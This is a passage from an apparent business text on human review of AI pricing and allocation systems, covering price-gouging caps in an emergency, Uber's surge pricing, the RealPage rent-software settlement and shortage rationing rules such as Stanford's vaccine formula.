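Miroshnichenko (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing*, argues that human approval makes old data easier to reuse. The paper studies a bandit, an algorithm that learns by trying options and gradually favouring those that earn most. The bandit recommends a nightly price, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. A small holiday let may have only five to eight booked nights a month, so a bandit that starts with no data could need two to three years to learn.

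The proposed solution is to train the algorithm on the property's past prices and bookings before it starts. This normally requires a correction, because the earlier pricing system would have chosen different prices. Miroshnichenko claims no correction is needed if the same person approved prices in both periods, and reports that the learning period fell from about 150 nights to 30.

The claim is wrong as a general rule. Suppose the owner accepts 80% of recommendations and charges €110 whenever she rejects one. If the old system recommended €100 and the new one recommends €120, most of the old prices are €100 and most of the new ones will be €120, even though the same owner approved both. The paper's own appendix states that the two sets of prices match only if the old and new systems recommend the same prices or the person always overrides them. The paper also reports a *p*-value of 0.000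 as evidence of a match, but such a low value is strong evidence of a difference.

The experimental evidence is also limited to one property with two rooms and 85 booked nights in four years, and the comparison of learning methods used simulated bookings. Miroshnichenko acknowledges that the simulation may be circular, because its demand model came from the same data that trained the algorithm. Even in the simulation, the method reduced the loss from choosing the wrong prices by only 11.7% after 50 nights and 6.4% after 200, compared with starting from scratch.

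One part of the method is still sensible. It combines estimates from the property's own history with general defaults, and gives the history more weight as bookings accumulate:

weight on the property's own history = booked nights / 200, up to a maximum of 1

The system ignores the history when there are fewer than 30 booked nights. With 85 booked nights, it gives the history a weight of 42.5% and the defaults the remaining 57.5%. This weighting changed the usual discount for a single free night between two bookings from 10% to about 7%.

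*Contextual Online Pricing with (Biased) Offline Data* (2025) treats old records more cautiously, allowing for a limited amount of bias in them. It also points out that earlier work assumed the data came from a fixed pricing policy, which is unrealistic if an algorithm kept adjusting the prices. A new check on overrides creates a similar problem. Once a retailer starts holding its managers' worst discounts, its old records contain many price cuts that would no longer go live, so it should give more weight to sales made since the check began.

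## Dynamic pricing in surges, emergencies and shared software

A check based on predicted profit, like Zalando's, doesn't help when the most profitable price is illegal. An emergency can make a legal price illegal within hours, and the firm may have only minutes to change it. The firm therefore has to decide in advance which events change its price limits and who acts when one occurs.

### A generator price, hour by hour

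Suppose a hardware chain in California sells a small hand-cranked generator, for charging phones and radios, at $40. Each one costs the chain $28, and its shops in one county have 300 in stock. On Tuesday morning, a storm is two days away.

At 8am, the weather service issues a storm warning for the county. The software stores $40 as the reference price and measures every limit on emergency goods from that price until the warning ends. If it measured a 15% daily limit from the previous day's price instead, the price could reach $46 on Tuesday and $52.90 on Wednesday.

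At 9am, the AI proposes $52. It forecasts demand for 500 generators at $40 and 350 at $52, so the chain would sell all 300 at either price and bring in $3,600 more at $52. The ordinary 15% limit reduces the price to $46, which goes live, and the system alerts a pricing manager that the limit was applied.

She has an hour to keep $46 or choose a lower price. If she doesn't answer, the price returns to $40. At 20 sales an hour, that fallback costs the chain $120 an hour, a small loss compared with the harm of raising the price of emergency goods without review. The alert should show that a declared emergency would lower the ceiling to $44. She could choose $44 now to avoid a second change, but in this case she keeps $46.

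At 2.10pm, the county declares an emergency. A legal cap of 10% over the earlier price now applies, and the software immediately cuts the price from $46 to $44. It does this without the manager's approval because the chain would not let her keep the price at $46. If the shop tills and the website take 15 minutes to update, about five customers will still pay $46. The software refunds each of them $2, or about $10 in total.

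At 3pm, the AI proposes $55. The hard limit blocks it, and the manager gets no new alert because she already knows why demand has risen.

| Limit | Trigger | Owner | Deadline | Fallback action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 15% above the reference price ($46) | The AI proposes more | Pricing manager | 1 hour | Return to $40 |
| Reference price fixed at $40 | A storm warning covers a county where the chain sells | Pricing manager, who confirms which goods count as emergency goods | 2 hours | Fix the price of everything on the longest list |
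| At most 10% above the reference price ($44) | The president, the governor, a county or a city declares an emergency | Compliance officer, who confirms the area and goods covered | Software acts at once; officer confirms within 2 hours | Keep the cap |
| Above $44 only with proof of higher costs | A supplier raises its price | Compliance officer | Before the price changes | Stay at $44 |
| New products at most 50% above cost | The chain first offers a product after the declaration | Compliance officer | Before it goes on sale | Keep it off sale |
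| Cap lasts until its official end date | That date is one day away | Compliance officer | The end date | Keep the cap |
| No rises on emergency goods | The feed of official declarations fails for 15 minutes | Engineer on call | 30 minutes | Apply the 10% cap wherever there is a storm warning |

Nearly every fallback leads to the lower price. That would be a poor rule for coats, but with generators the chain could lose far more by overcharging than by undercharging. Charging $52 instead of $44 for all 300 generators would bring in an extra $2,400. The Los Angeles County District Attorney's *Price Gouging* lists civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, along with refunds, fines of up to $10,000 and up to a year in jail. A single violation could therefore cost more than the chain would gain from the whole stock.

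Under the cap, more people want generators than the chain has to sell. The chain could limit each customer to one, but it would then have to decide how to allocate generators as well as how to price them.

### The law behind the cap

California's rule, section 396 of its Penal Code, applies as soon as the president, the governor, or a city or county executive officer declares an emergency, according to the California Attorney General's *FAQs on Price Gouging*. Software that monitors only the governor's announcements would have missed the county's declaration at 2.10pm.

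According to Los Angeles County, the cap usually lasts 30 days, or 180 days for reconstruction and emergency cleanup services, but officials can extend it. *Price Gouging*, a page from the governor's emergency office (Cal OES), shows protections after the storms of late December 2025 running until 22 June 2026 in six counties. A firm that had programmed a 30-day cap would have lifted it about five months too soon.

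It is hard to decide which price counts as the earlier price. The Source on Healthcare's *Cal. Penal Code § 396* summarises the rule as 10% above what the seller charged immediately before the declaration. The hardware chain was charging $46 by then, so on a literal reading its ceiling would be $50.60. That reading would let sellers raise their own ceiling by raising prices as a storm approached. Caseria's *Amended California Price Gouging Law Closes Potential Loopholes* lists the date of the earlier price among the gaps that the state closed during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a declaration can now set an earlier date. The chain cannot know at 9am which date the county will choose, so it uses $40 as the earlier price. Adding 10% gives $44, which is within the cap on either reading.

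A seller can raise a price by more than 10% if its own costs have risen. The law firm Proskauer quotes the limit as 10% above the sum of the seller's cost and its customary markup. Suppose the generator's supplier raises its price from $28 to $35. Adding the usual $12 markup gives $47, and 10% above that is $51.70. The compliance officer would be wise to approve no more than $47, because the supplier's invoice shows a cost increase of only $7.

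This exception suits a shop with fixed markups. If an AI has changed a price every day for a year, the seller can't point to one customary markup, and Proskauer suggests that such sellers may have to calculate an average. The chain should keep a record of its costs and prices from before the storm. It should also stop the AI from applying the exception on its own, since the AI proposed $52 because of higher demand, which is not a cost.

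Products that a seller introduces after the declaration have no earlier price, so the California Attorney General's page gives a different limit of 50% above the seller's cost. If the chain first stocks a power bank on Wednesday at a cost of $20, it can charge at most $30.

Other states' statutes differ in the size of the increase they allow and in what they compare it with:

| State | What the law bans | Compared with | Ceiling for the $40 generator |
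|---|---|---|---|
| California | More than 10% | The seller's earlier price | $44 |
| New Jersey | More than 10% | The seller's earlier price | $44 |
| Pennsylvania | An "unconscionably excessive" price, presumed at 20% or more | Average local price over the previous seven days | Just under $48, if rivals also charge $40 |
| Florida | A "gross disparity" | Average price over the previous 30 days | No fixed figure |
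| New York | An "unconscionably excessive" price | Price just before the disruption | No fixed figure |

Sellers in all five can defend an increase by pointing to higher costs. New York's law also covers disruptions that are "imminently threatened", so the chain's $46 might be a problem there even before the storm arrives. The state's highest court ruled in 1988 against a dealer who had raised generator prices by up to 67% after Hurricane Gloria. Software can apply California's percentage by itself, but in Florida or New York somebody has to choose a number that a court would probably accept. A chain that sells in several states could apply the 10% limit everywhere.

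Prosecutors use these laws. After the Southern California fires of January 2025, the governor's proclamation triggered section 396, which also limits rents, according to the law firm Allen Matkins. California's attorney general soon charged an estate agent with raising the rent on a house by 38% after a couple who had lost their home applied to rent it.

The rule can also change. California's legislature passed another amendment to section 396 on 31 August 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB1365*, 2026). So someone at the chain has to be responsible for the cap's definition as well as its daily operation.

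### Uber in New York and Sydney

Uber's surge pricing raises fares when people request more rides than the available drivers can provide. The higher fare draws drivers to the area and leads some passengers to wait. After complaints about fares in bad weather, Uber agreed with New York's attorney general in July 2014 to limit surges during "abnormal disruptions of the market", a phrase from the state's price-gouging law.

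The limit was based on Uber's prices over the previous 60 days. Uber would exclude the three highest prices charged on different days and stay within the remaining range. For example, if the highest multiples of the normal fare on four separate days were 4, 3.5, 3 and 2.5, and every other day was lower, Uber could charge up to 2.5 times the normal fare during a blizzard. The formula allows ordinary surges but prevents one extreme night from setting the ceiling for an emergency. Uber said it would apply the policy across the United States.

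On 15 December 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney. As people tried to leave the area, Uber's software raised fares to about four times normal, with a A$100 minimum. The company's local account first defended the increase as a way to attract drivers. Uber then made rides out of the centre free, refunded passengers who had already paid, and later apologised for not stopping the surge immediately.

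Uber had based its New York trigger on US law and written it in response to one kind of harm, so it did not protect passengers during the Sydney siege five months later. The surge algorithm worked as designed, but its inputs were ride requests and available drivers, which can follow much the same pattern after a concert as during a siege.

A better trigger would have checked whether the surge was unusual for the time and place. Fares often double in a city centre late on a Saturday, but not on a Monday morning. The system could have capped fares at 1.5 times the normal level and given someone on duty five minutes to find out what was happening. If nobody answered, it could have kept the cap. Cancelled trains or sudden rain would cause most of these alerts, but a false alarm would only lower fares for a few minutes.

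A serious argument against any such cap is that people fleeing a siege need drivers, and higher pay attracts them. Uber eventually addressed this by keeping drivers' rates high while passengers rode free. The software had treated the fare and the driver's pay as one number until people separated them. A firm that plans ahead can budget for the difference, instead of working it out while customers complain publicly about their fares.

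### How RealPage allegedly pushed landlords to accept

RealPage recommends rents to landlords, many of whom compete with one another. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) calls it the largest supplier of such software for ordinary American apartment buildings. The department and several states sued it in August 2024, alleging that its recommendations drew on rival landlords' confidential data, such as signed leases and expected occupancy, and that RealPage designed the software to align landlords' prices. RealPage has settled the department's case without admitting wrongdoing, so no trial tested these claims.

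The amended complaint, printed in the Federal Register (2025), says that each morning a property manager could accept the recommended rent for each floor plan, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one. She could accept many recommendations at once but had to reject them one at a time, giving a business reason for each, and simply preferring a different price was not enough. As in the hotels, rejecting a recommendation took more effort than accepting it. A RealPage adviser also read her reasons and, if he disagreed, took the dispute to her regional manager.

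The software could also automatically accept recommended rent changes within default limits of 3% a day and 8% a week. A landlord could choose to have larger recommendations reduced to the limit instead of held for review. As with the textbook on Amazon, such limits only slow a price increase. If the software kept recommending increases and nobody stepped in, a rent of $1,500 could rise by 8% a week to about $2,041 in four weeks.

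According to the complaint, RealPage told its staff to check that auto-accept was on when a landlord joined. If a landlord refused, advisers were to suggest turning it on with limits of 0%, so that it accepted nothing. They then only had to persuade the landlord to widen the limits. Internal training said the eventual aim was for clients to run the feature with "very wide parameters". A firm should set a decision boundary according to how far it trusts the AI, but the complaint describes a vendor moving that boundary step by step for its own reasons.

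Landlords still accepted only 40% to 50% of RealPage's recommendations between January 2017 and June 2023, where RealPage counted an acceptance if the final rent was within 1% of the recommended one. The plaintiffs argue in their complaint that this understates the software's influence, because more than 85% of final rents were within 5% of the recommendation ($100 on a $2,000 rent). But an experienced manager might have chosen a similar rent without the software, so closeness alone cannot show influence. The metals retailer asked for a person's own price first, but nobody had done this with the property managers.

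The complaint's more important allegation is that managers could override only part of the pricing decision. After a manager set the rent for a floor plan, the software still adjusted it for each apartment and lease length, allegedly using rivals' data. A landlord who overrode every recommendation would still have charged rents influenced by this data.

### What the judgment requires

The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), filed on 24 November 2025, deals with these features one by one:

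| Alleged feature | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Auto-accept came with default limits | Each user must set the limits, including the largest increase and decrease |
| Recommendations could rise above the top of a market range but not fall below the bottom | Users must be able to let recommendations fall below the range as far as they can rise above it |
| Guardrails favoured increases | Any limit on daily changes must be the same percentage in both directions, and the user chooses it |
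| Rejecting a rent took more work and brought in an adviser | The software may not prohibit, discourage or impede rejections |
| Advisers pressed landlords to accept | RealPage may not require or reward acceptance, or reward its staff for obtaining it |

Limits that allow larger increases than decreases can raise rents even when the forecast is sound. Suppose the best rent for an apartment alternates daily between $2,000 and $2,100, and the software may raise the rent it charges by up to 5% a day but lower it by only 2%. From $2,100, the rent charged can fall only to $2,058 before the next rise. Renters who sign on days when the best rent is $2,000 pay $58 a month too much, although every change stays within the limits.

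The proposed judgment also requires RealPage, with narrow exceptions, to stop using rival landlords' confidential data to generate recommendations. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. A monitor will check compliance for three years. The judgment lasts seven years, but the department can end it after four.

The ban on impeding rejections leaves room for asking for reasons or sending a doubtful override to a second person, both of which can improve decisions. It lets landlords record why they rejected a price, and it binds RealPage, not every firm that checks its own staff. A retailer reviewing a merchandiser's discount wants the best price for itself, but an adviser who works for a vendor with competing clients may have other interests and should not be the second person.

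The court has since entered the judgment. The American Antitrust Institute (2026) criticized the proposal in a commentary sent to the department in February. In its *Response to Public Comments* (2026), the department considered eight comments and stood by the settlement. Dixon (2026) reports in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* that a federal judge approved the settlement in May, and a July filing by the Justice Department (2026) refers to the judgment as entered.

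A group of states continued their suit against RealPage after the federal settlement, asking the court to reject the company's argument that the settlement had made their case moot (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). Renters had also sued, and a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

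### An experiment in which the algorithm lowered prices

The RealPage case suggests that shared software raises prices, but the laboratory experiment by Normann and colleagues found that it can lower them when people are free to refuse it. Two sellers competed for 60 simulated customers, who would each pay up to 4 and always bought from the cheaper seller. If both sellers charged 4, each earned 120 a round, but a seller who dropped to 3 while the other stayed at 4 took every customer and earned 180.

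The researchers' algorithm had played against other algorithms and learned to prevent undercutting. It charged 4 as long as both sellers did. If its rival undercut it, it charged 1 in the next round, and it returned to 4 once both had charged 1. A seller that undercut it therefore earned 210 over two rounds (180, then 30), compared with 240 for staying at 4. The participants had played practice rounds against the algorithm and seen how well it performed.

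Each participant played five games of many rounds. These were the average market prices in the first and last:

| | No algorithm | Full delegation | Recommendations people could override |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 2.52 | 3.16 | 2.09 |
| Fifth game | 3.12 | 2.72 | 2.22 |

Prices were consistently lower only where people could override the algorithm. Delegation raised prices in the first game and lowered them in the fifth, but made no statistically significant difference over all five. The statement in the paper's abstract that prices were lower in both groups with an algorithm is true of the fifth game but not of the first.

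When both sellers delegated fully, the price was always 4, the worst result for customers. Usually, though, at least one seller kept control. People undercut the algorithm, it punished them, and they often did not return to 4 afterwards. Without an algorithm, pairs of people gradually learned to keep prices high.

In this experiment, the overrides that cost sellers money also kept prices down for their customers. This gives some support to the judgment's ban on pressuring landlords to accept recommended prices, since such pressure would remove those overrides. It also means that higher adherence can harm the public even when it raises a firm's profit.

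The experiment cannot show how RealPage affected rents. It had two sellers and six possible prices, its algorithm used no confidential data, and no adviser called the participants' bosses when they charged less.

### Whether a person's approval changes the firm's duties

Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 American apartments, reviewed RealPage's recommendations every day, but the Justice Department still sued it. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), it sued because Willow Bridge allegedly gave RealPage its confidential data, benefited from its competitors' data and agreed to use the software as RealPage had designed it. If those were the violations, a manager who carefully approved each rent would not have prevented any of them.

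Under a settlement proposed in July 2026, Willow Bridge may not use outside software that relies on other landlords' confidential data or sets a minimum rent based on competitors' rents. If it uses outside software, it must obtain a certificate of compliance from the vendor or accept a monitor. Any firm that buys pricing software should find out whose data goes into the recommendations before it designs a review screen.

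California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, also prohibits coercing another firm into adopting a price from an algorithm that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data.

Who approved the price also matters little under price-gouging law. Section 396 applies to whoever sells the goods or offers them for sale, and its exceptions concern costs. A pricing manager's approval of $52 after the declaration would not make the price legal, and would mainly create a record that someone at the chain had seen it.

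Disclosure laws, by contrast, depend on how the firm set the price. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which took effect in November 2025, covers prices that an algorithm sets using a customer's personal data. With some exemptions, the seller must display this notice beside the price: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Since 2022, the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive has required online sellers to tell customers before they buy if automated decision-making has personalised the price. Neither law requires a notice just because a price changes with demand.

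Under rules like these, the hardware chain therefore owes no notice if it charges everyone in the county $44 for the generator, but it does if its app offers one customer $41 and another $44 because of what they bought last year. A manager's approval of that discount scheme in the spring is unlikely to remove the duty, because she did not choose either customer's price.

The answer is less clear when a person sets each price, as the salespeople at the metals retailer did after seeing a model's suggestion. A European seller could then argue that the decision was not automated. That argument would be hard to make if the person accepted hundreds of prices with one click. Adding a line of text beside the price is much easier than having the argument.

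## Deciding who is supplied first in a shortage

A price cap leaves the hardware chain with more buyers than generators. Selling them first come, first served is still an allocation rule, and it favours people who live nearby and can leave work early. A manufacturer has to choose its rule more deliberately because it knows which customers will go short.

Suppose a manufacturer has orders for 1,400 pulse oximeters, fingertip clips that measure blood oxygen, but has only 1,000 to sell. A hospital group wants 400, on which the manufacturer earns a margin of $10 each. A retail chain wants 700 at a margin of $25, and a group of small distributors wants 300 at a margin of $18.

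### Putting the choice into numbers

The AI system needs an objective and a set of constraints. If the objective is this month's profit, and *h*, *r* and *d* are the numbers that go to the hospitals, the retailer and the distributors, it maximises

10*h* + 25*r* + 18*d*

The total cannot exceed 1,000, and no customer can get more than it ordered. The manufacturer can also set floors, which are the minimum shares of their orders that customers must receive. For example, an 80% floor for the hospitals means *h* must be at least 320.

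| Rule | Hospitals (want 400) | Retailer (wants 700) | Distributors (want 300) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 0 | 700 | 300 | $22,900 |
| 80% floor for hospitals | 320 | 680 | 0 | $20,200 |
| 80% floor for hospitals, 50% for everyone else | 320 | 530 | 150 | $19,150 |
| Equal shares (71% of each order) | 286 | 500 | 214 | $19,212 |

The last two rules differ by only $62 in profit, but equal shares would give the distributors 64 more oximeters, 34 taken from the hospitals and 30 from the retailer. The profit difference is too small to be the basis for choosing between the rules.

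These profits include only this month's margins. If a contract has a penalty for late delivery, the software can include the exact amount, but it can only roughly estimate whether a retailer that gets 530 of its 700 units will find another supplier. The screen should show that estimate on a separate line.

The software can also discard any option that is worse than another on at least one measure and better on none, but people must first specify which measures matter. If the manufacturer cares only about profit and the hospitals, equal shares is a poor rule. The manufacturer could give the hospitals the same 286 units, fill the retailer's whole order and earn $1,400 more, leaving the distributors with 14 units. If it also cares about the distributors, equal shares can't be ruled out this way. Neither can any of the four plans in the table, so the software has no grounds for choosing between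 them.

Public health researchers face the same problem when they compare ways to divide a vaccine. Rumpler, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness and efficiency considerations in COVID-19 vaccine allocation strategies*, compared vaccinating front-line workers with vaccinating people aged 65 to 74. They estimated lives saved and years of life saved for each racial and ethnic group and each US state. A manufacturer's table could also show more than one measure of benefit, such as units delivered and days of treatment covered, since a rule may score well on one and badly on the other.

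### Where the cost of a hospital unit jumps

If oximeters are first allocated for maximum profit, each one then given to the hospitals has to come from another customer. Taking it from the distributors reduces profit the least, by $8, because a unit earns $18 from them and $10 from the hospitals. After 300 units the distributors have none left, so the next one comes from the retailer and reduces profit by $15.

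The 80% floor therefore costs 300 × $8 + 20 × $15, or $2,700. Its shadow price is $15, because raising it by one more unit would take that unit from the retailer. Raising the floor by one percentage point of the hospitals' order costs $32 up to 75% and $60 above that.

A manager who saw only the average cost of the 320 units, $8.44 each, could easily miss this jump. She might expect the hospitals' remaining 80 units to cost about $675, but they would cost $1,200.

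She should also see the jump because it affects who runs short. The first 300 units are cheap only because they come from small distributors, who may supply rural clinics that no hospital group serves. When the cost rises to $15, the distributors have nothing left. The screen could show this in one line: "Up to 300 units: $8 each, taken from distributors. Above 300: $15 each, taken from the retailer." If she then sets a 50% floor for the distributors, the jump comes at 150 units and the same 320 units for the hospitals cost $3,750.

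The manufacturer could instead put a value on supplying hospitals, as Zalando's α does for revenue now, by adding a bonus to the $10 margin on each hospital unit. With a bonus below $8, the optimiser sends the hospitals nothing. Between $8 and $15 it sends them 300 units, and above $15 it sends them all 400. No bonus will reliably produce 320, because at exactly $15 every quantity from 300 to 400 scores the same. A small change in the bonus can also move 100 units or more. Floors are easier to control, and a manager can explain them to a customer.

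The manager can use the shadow price of stock to judge how much it's worth paying for more. Under the 80% hospital floor, the next 20 oximeters would complete the retailer's order and earn $25 each. The 300 after that would go to the distributors at $18 each, and the last 80 to the hospitals at $10 each.

Suppose another factory offers up to 400 oximeters at $15 above the usual cost. On profit alone, the manufacturer should buy 320 and gain $1,100. The other 80 would lose $5 each, so supplying the hospitals in full would cost $400, compared with $1,200 if those units came from the retailer. Buying all 400 fills every order and leaves the firm $700 better off than under the floor. The software should therefore report the shadow price of stock before anyone decides how to divide it.

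### Which parts people should settle, and when

Once people have chosen the rule, the AI can work out the quantities, costs and timing. Suppose 500 of the oximeters arrive now and 500 in two weeks, and the hospitals have four days' stock while the other customers have three weeks'. The software can send the hospitals all 320 of their units from the first delivery. Every customer still gets the same total and nobody runs out while waiting, so a person has no conflict to resolve.

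People should choose the priority classes (customer groups ranked by importance), the floors and the exceptions. They also have to decide what happens when the floors can't all be met. The floors in the third row of the table add up to 820 units, so if only 700 arrive, an optimiser with those floors as constraints will find no solution. A rule that puts the hospitals first would give them their 320 and divide the other 380 in proportion to the remaining floors, with 266 for the retailer and 114 for the distributors.

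The firm should set the classes before a disruption, while nobody knows which customers will need them. Once a shortage starts, a sales manager who earns commission on the retailer's orders knows how much a 50% floor for distributors would cost her. The firm also has less time to test the rule, and customers will reasonably suspect that a new rule favours whoever complained most.

Customer classes that are fixed early may not fit the shortage that arrives. A firm that ranked its customers for a port strike might find that a disease outbreak makes care homes more urgent than hospitals. Firms should therefore fix the principles early, along with who may change them, and keep the list of customers in each class up to date.

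Amazon used very simple priority classes in March 2020, when online orders surged and its warehouses couldn't take in everything that sellers wanted to send. Amazon told sellers in *Temporarily prioritizing products coming into our fulfillment centers* (2020) that it would prioritize household staples, medical supplies and other high-demand products, and it stopped accepting new shipments of everything else until 5 April. According to Truckinginfo, most of the products Amazon still accepted were in six categories, including groceries, baby products and pet supplies.

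Amazon's warehouses were short of capacity to receive and restock goods. The announcement doesn't mention AI, and ordinary software can apply a list of categories. The list was useful because sellers could tell whether their goods qualified and it had an end date. But categories are crude. A desk for somebody suddenly working from home may have mattered more that month than a hair dryer, which Amazon's list put in an accepted category.

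The United States also chose broad classes for its COVID-19 vaccines. On 1 December 2020, more than two weeks before Stanford gave its first doses, a federal advisory committee recommended starting with health care personnel and residents of long-term care facilities (Dooling, Marin and colleagues, 2020, *The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices’ Updated Interim Recommendation*). The decision came early, but Parker, Persad and Peek (2022) argue in *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols* that the class of health workers was too broad to fit the committee's own principles of maximising benefits, promoting justice and reducing health inequities. They think facing the trade-offs between those principles might have prevented such mistakes and saved lives.

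Firms that give planners AI tools have another reason to write the classes down. Shurrab and Jonsson (2026), in *Augmentation or overwhelm?*, compared planners' job descriptions at four companies, including Amazon and Colgate-Palmolive, that had adopted or were building generative AI with those at similar companies that had not. They also interviewed four senior managers. Planners at the four companies gained authority, but it became less clear what they were supposed to decide. The study didn't cover a shortage, but a planner should know before one begins whether she may cut off a distributor.

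### Seven doses for 1,300 doctors

A broad class such as "health workers" still leaves an employer to decide which workers come first. Stanford Medicine used a formula to allocate its first vaccine doses, about 5,000, among its staff. Only seven went to its roughly 1,300 residents and fellows, doctors in training who were treating COVID-19 patients, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine passes over front-line residents, fellows in initial vaccine allocation* (2020). Some senior doctors who were working from home were on the list.

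The formula used no machine learning. It gave each employee a score between 0 and 3.48, based on factors such as age, job and state guidelines (The Stanford Daily, *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents*, 2020). Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* reports that people aged 65 and over or 25 and under got points for age. Jobs and departments got points for how common COVID-19 was among their staff, the share of their tests that came back positive, and their share of all tests collected.

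Most residents fell between the lower and upper age bands. They also moved between units. ProPublica's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) describes an email in which a chief resident told colleagues that residents had no assigned location to enter in the formula. If that is right, Stanford treated missing data as low risk. A safer rule would send every case with a missing value to a human reviewer, who could see that a resident without a fixed unit may work in all the dangerous ones.

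Stanford may also have chosen the wrong objective. Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, point out that a formula meant to prevent deaths will put more weight on age than one meant to prevent infections. In the state guidelines that fed into the score, the California Department of Public Health (2020) aimed both to keep health services running and to prevent severe illness in the people at highest risk, and these aims could conflict in the same way. It also said there was too little evidence to know whether the vaccine stopped people from spreading the virus, which made it reasonable to give weight to the recipient's own risk.

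But even a formula that aims only to prevent deaths should have ranked many residents above colleagues who worked from home. A person's risk of dying is the chance of infection multiplied by the chance of dying if infected. Suppose an older doctor at home is 20 times as likely as a resident to die if infected, but only a hundredth as likely to catch the virus. Her risk of dying is then a fifth of the resident's. A formula that adds points for age and exposure can still rank her first, because her points for age can outweigh her low exposure.

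The size of the delivery mattered too. The chair of paediatrics wrote that most residents and fellows fell within the first 10,000 doses, but that leaders "did not recognize that essentially none would fall in the first wave". If more than 650 of the 1,300 had been spread evenly through those 10,000 places, more than 325 would have been in the first 5,000. A firm should therefore test an allocation rule at several levels of supply and check what each group receives. Andrew Beam, an AI researcher at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that Stanford could have found the fault just by asking staff to enter their job, age and level of training.

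None of these reports names anyone who approved the rule, and members of the vaccine committee declined The Stanford Daily's interview requests. Stanford Health Care's *With guidance from faculty experts, Stanford Medicine prepares to deploy COVID-19 vaccine* shows that the planning committee included a member of the federal advisory committee, so expertise was available. That doesn't establish that the planning committee approved the formula or saw its results.

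The accounts of the final week also conflict. The chief residents wrote in a letter that they understood that leaders had identified the error on Tuesday and decided not to revise the list before its release on Thursday (quoted in New Hampshire Public Radio, *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents*, 2020). An anonymous resident said that people had reviewed the results several times. Stanford's chief medical officer, Niraj Sehgal, told The Stanford Daily that the lists were meant for review, but "became published and interpreted as final". He declined to comment on whether leaders had known about an error before the release.

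On either account, the process included a review, but the list could go out before the review was finished. Software could have held the list until a named person approved it, and shown that person the number of doses for each group.

One manager told protesters that the algorithm "clearly didn't work", according to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020). The chief residents had already written that people are responsible for overseeing such algorithms. Stanford's leaders then apologised and took "complete responsibility". They were right to do this, but they did it without telling staff who had made the decision.

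The correction was chaotic at first. The chair of surgery asked colleagues on the list to bring a resident to take their place, and one doctor described Friday's vaccinations as first come, first served. Departments then replaced the formula in deciding who was eligible. By Monday night, more than 600 residents and fellows had received a dose. The revised plan sorted workplaces into three levels of exposure, with emergency departments, intensive care and COVID-19 units in the highest.

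The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had started with classes like these. A group of doctors, administrators and experts in ethics and equity put everyone who worked in the highest-risk areas, including cleaners, into one class. One surgical fellow got an early appointment by lottery. Government Technology reports that just over half of the first 896 staff vaccinated were nurses or medical residents. According to an interview in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021), many other hospitals used an even simpler rule based only on a person's department.

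This comparison doesn't prove that formulas are worse than committees. UCSF's committee chose a sensible objective, while Stanford's formula was apparently built around a poor one, so Stanford might have done as well as UCSF with a formula that ranked people by their actual exposure. Both hospitals also used rules written by people, so neither case shows how well today's AI systems would apply a rule.

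### Triggers for a shortage

Even a good set of classes will produce some results that a person should check. During a shortage, though, almost every customer gets less than it ordered. A trigger that escalated every unfilled order would send the supply manager her entire customer list. These triggers are narrower, and the numbers are starting points:

| Trigger | Measurable form | What the person decides |
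|---|---|---|
| Days of cover | A critical user's stock will run out before its next delivery, with a margin of two days | Whether to bring its delivery forward or release reserve stock |
| A customer below its floor | Planned deliveries for the next two weeks fall below the agreed share | Which floor gives way |
| A critical user affected | The plan cuts the supply of anyone on the critical list, or a customer outside it reports a risk to patients | Whether to make an exception |
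| Supplier failure | Expected stock falls by 10%, or a delivery is three days late | Whether to switch to the shortage rules |

If nobody answers in time, the fallback could be to immediately ship three days' supply to a critical user who is about to run out. This prevents the worst outcome and commits little stock.

Days of cover is stock divided by daily use. It should account for deliveries, because a customer can have enough stock today and still be on course to run out. Suppose the hospital group uses 20 oximeters each working day and has 60 in stock. At its 80% floor, it receives 16 a day, so its stock falls by 4 a day and runs out after 15 working days. The plan meets the floor throughout, so only a trigger based on projected stock will warn the manager that the floor is too low for a long shortage.

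The critical-user trigger needs a list of critical users that somebody keeps up to date. It also needs a way for customers to reach a person, because the firm's records may not show that a small distributor is the only supplier to a children's clinic. Karen Hao, who reported on Stanford's formula for MIT Technology Review, told Marketplace that staff had no way to give feedback once the formula was in use.

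A manager can grant exceptions more easily with some stock in reserve. The manufacturer could hold back 50 of the retailer's 530 oximeters until the last week of the month. If an urgent case appears, the manager can help without taking back stock already promised to someone else. Otherwise, the retailer gets the units late. At worst, neither the retailer nor anyone else still wants them, and the manufacturer loses $1,250 in margin.

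### When customers order more than they need

Rationing gives customers a reason to exaggerate their orders. Under equal shares, the retailer orders 700 oximeters and gets 500. If it orders 1,400 while the others order honestly, total orders rise to 2,100 and each customer gets 48% of its order. The retailer receives 667, the hospitals' share drops from 286 to 190, and the distributors' drops from 214 to 143. By ordering 1,633, the retailer could get all 700 it wants.

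The hospitals and distributors can see this too. If everyone doubles their order, each customer gets the same number as before, but the AI's data now shows orders for 2,800 oximeters instead of 1,400. If the manufacturer expands production to match, half the orders may disappear as soon as customers can get what they need. Shortages lead to over-ordering in the Beer Game too.

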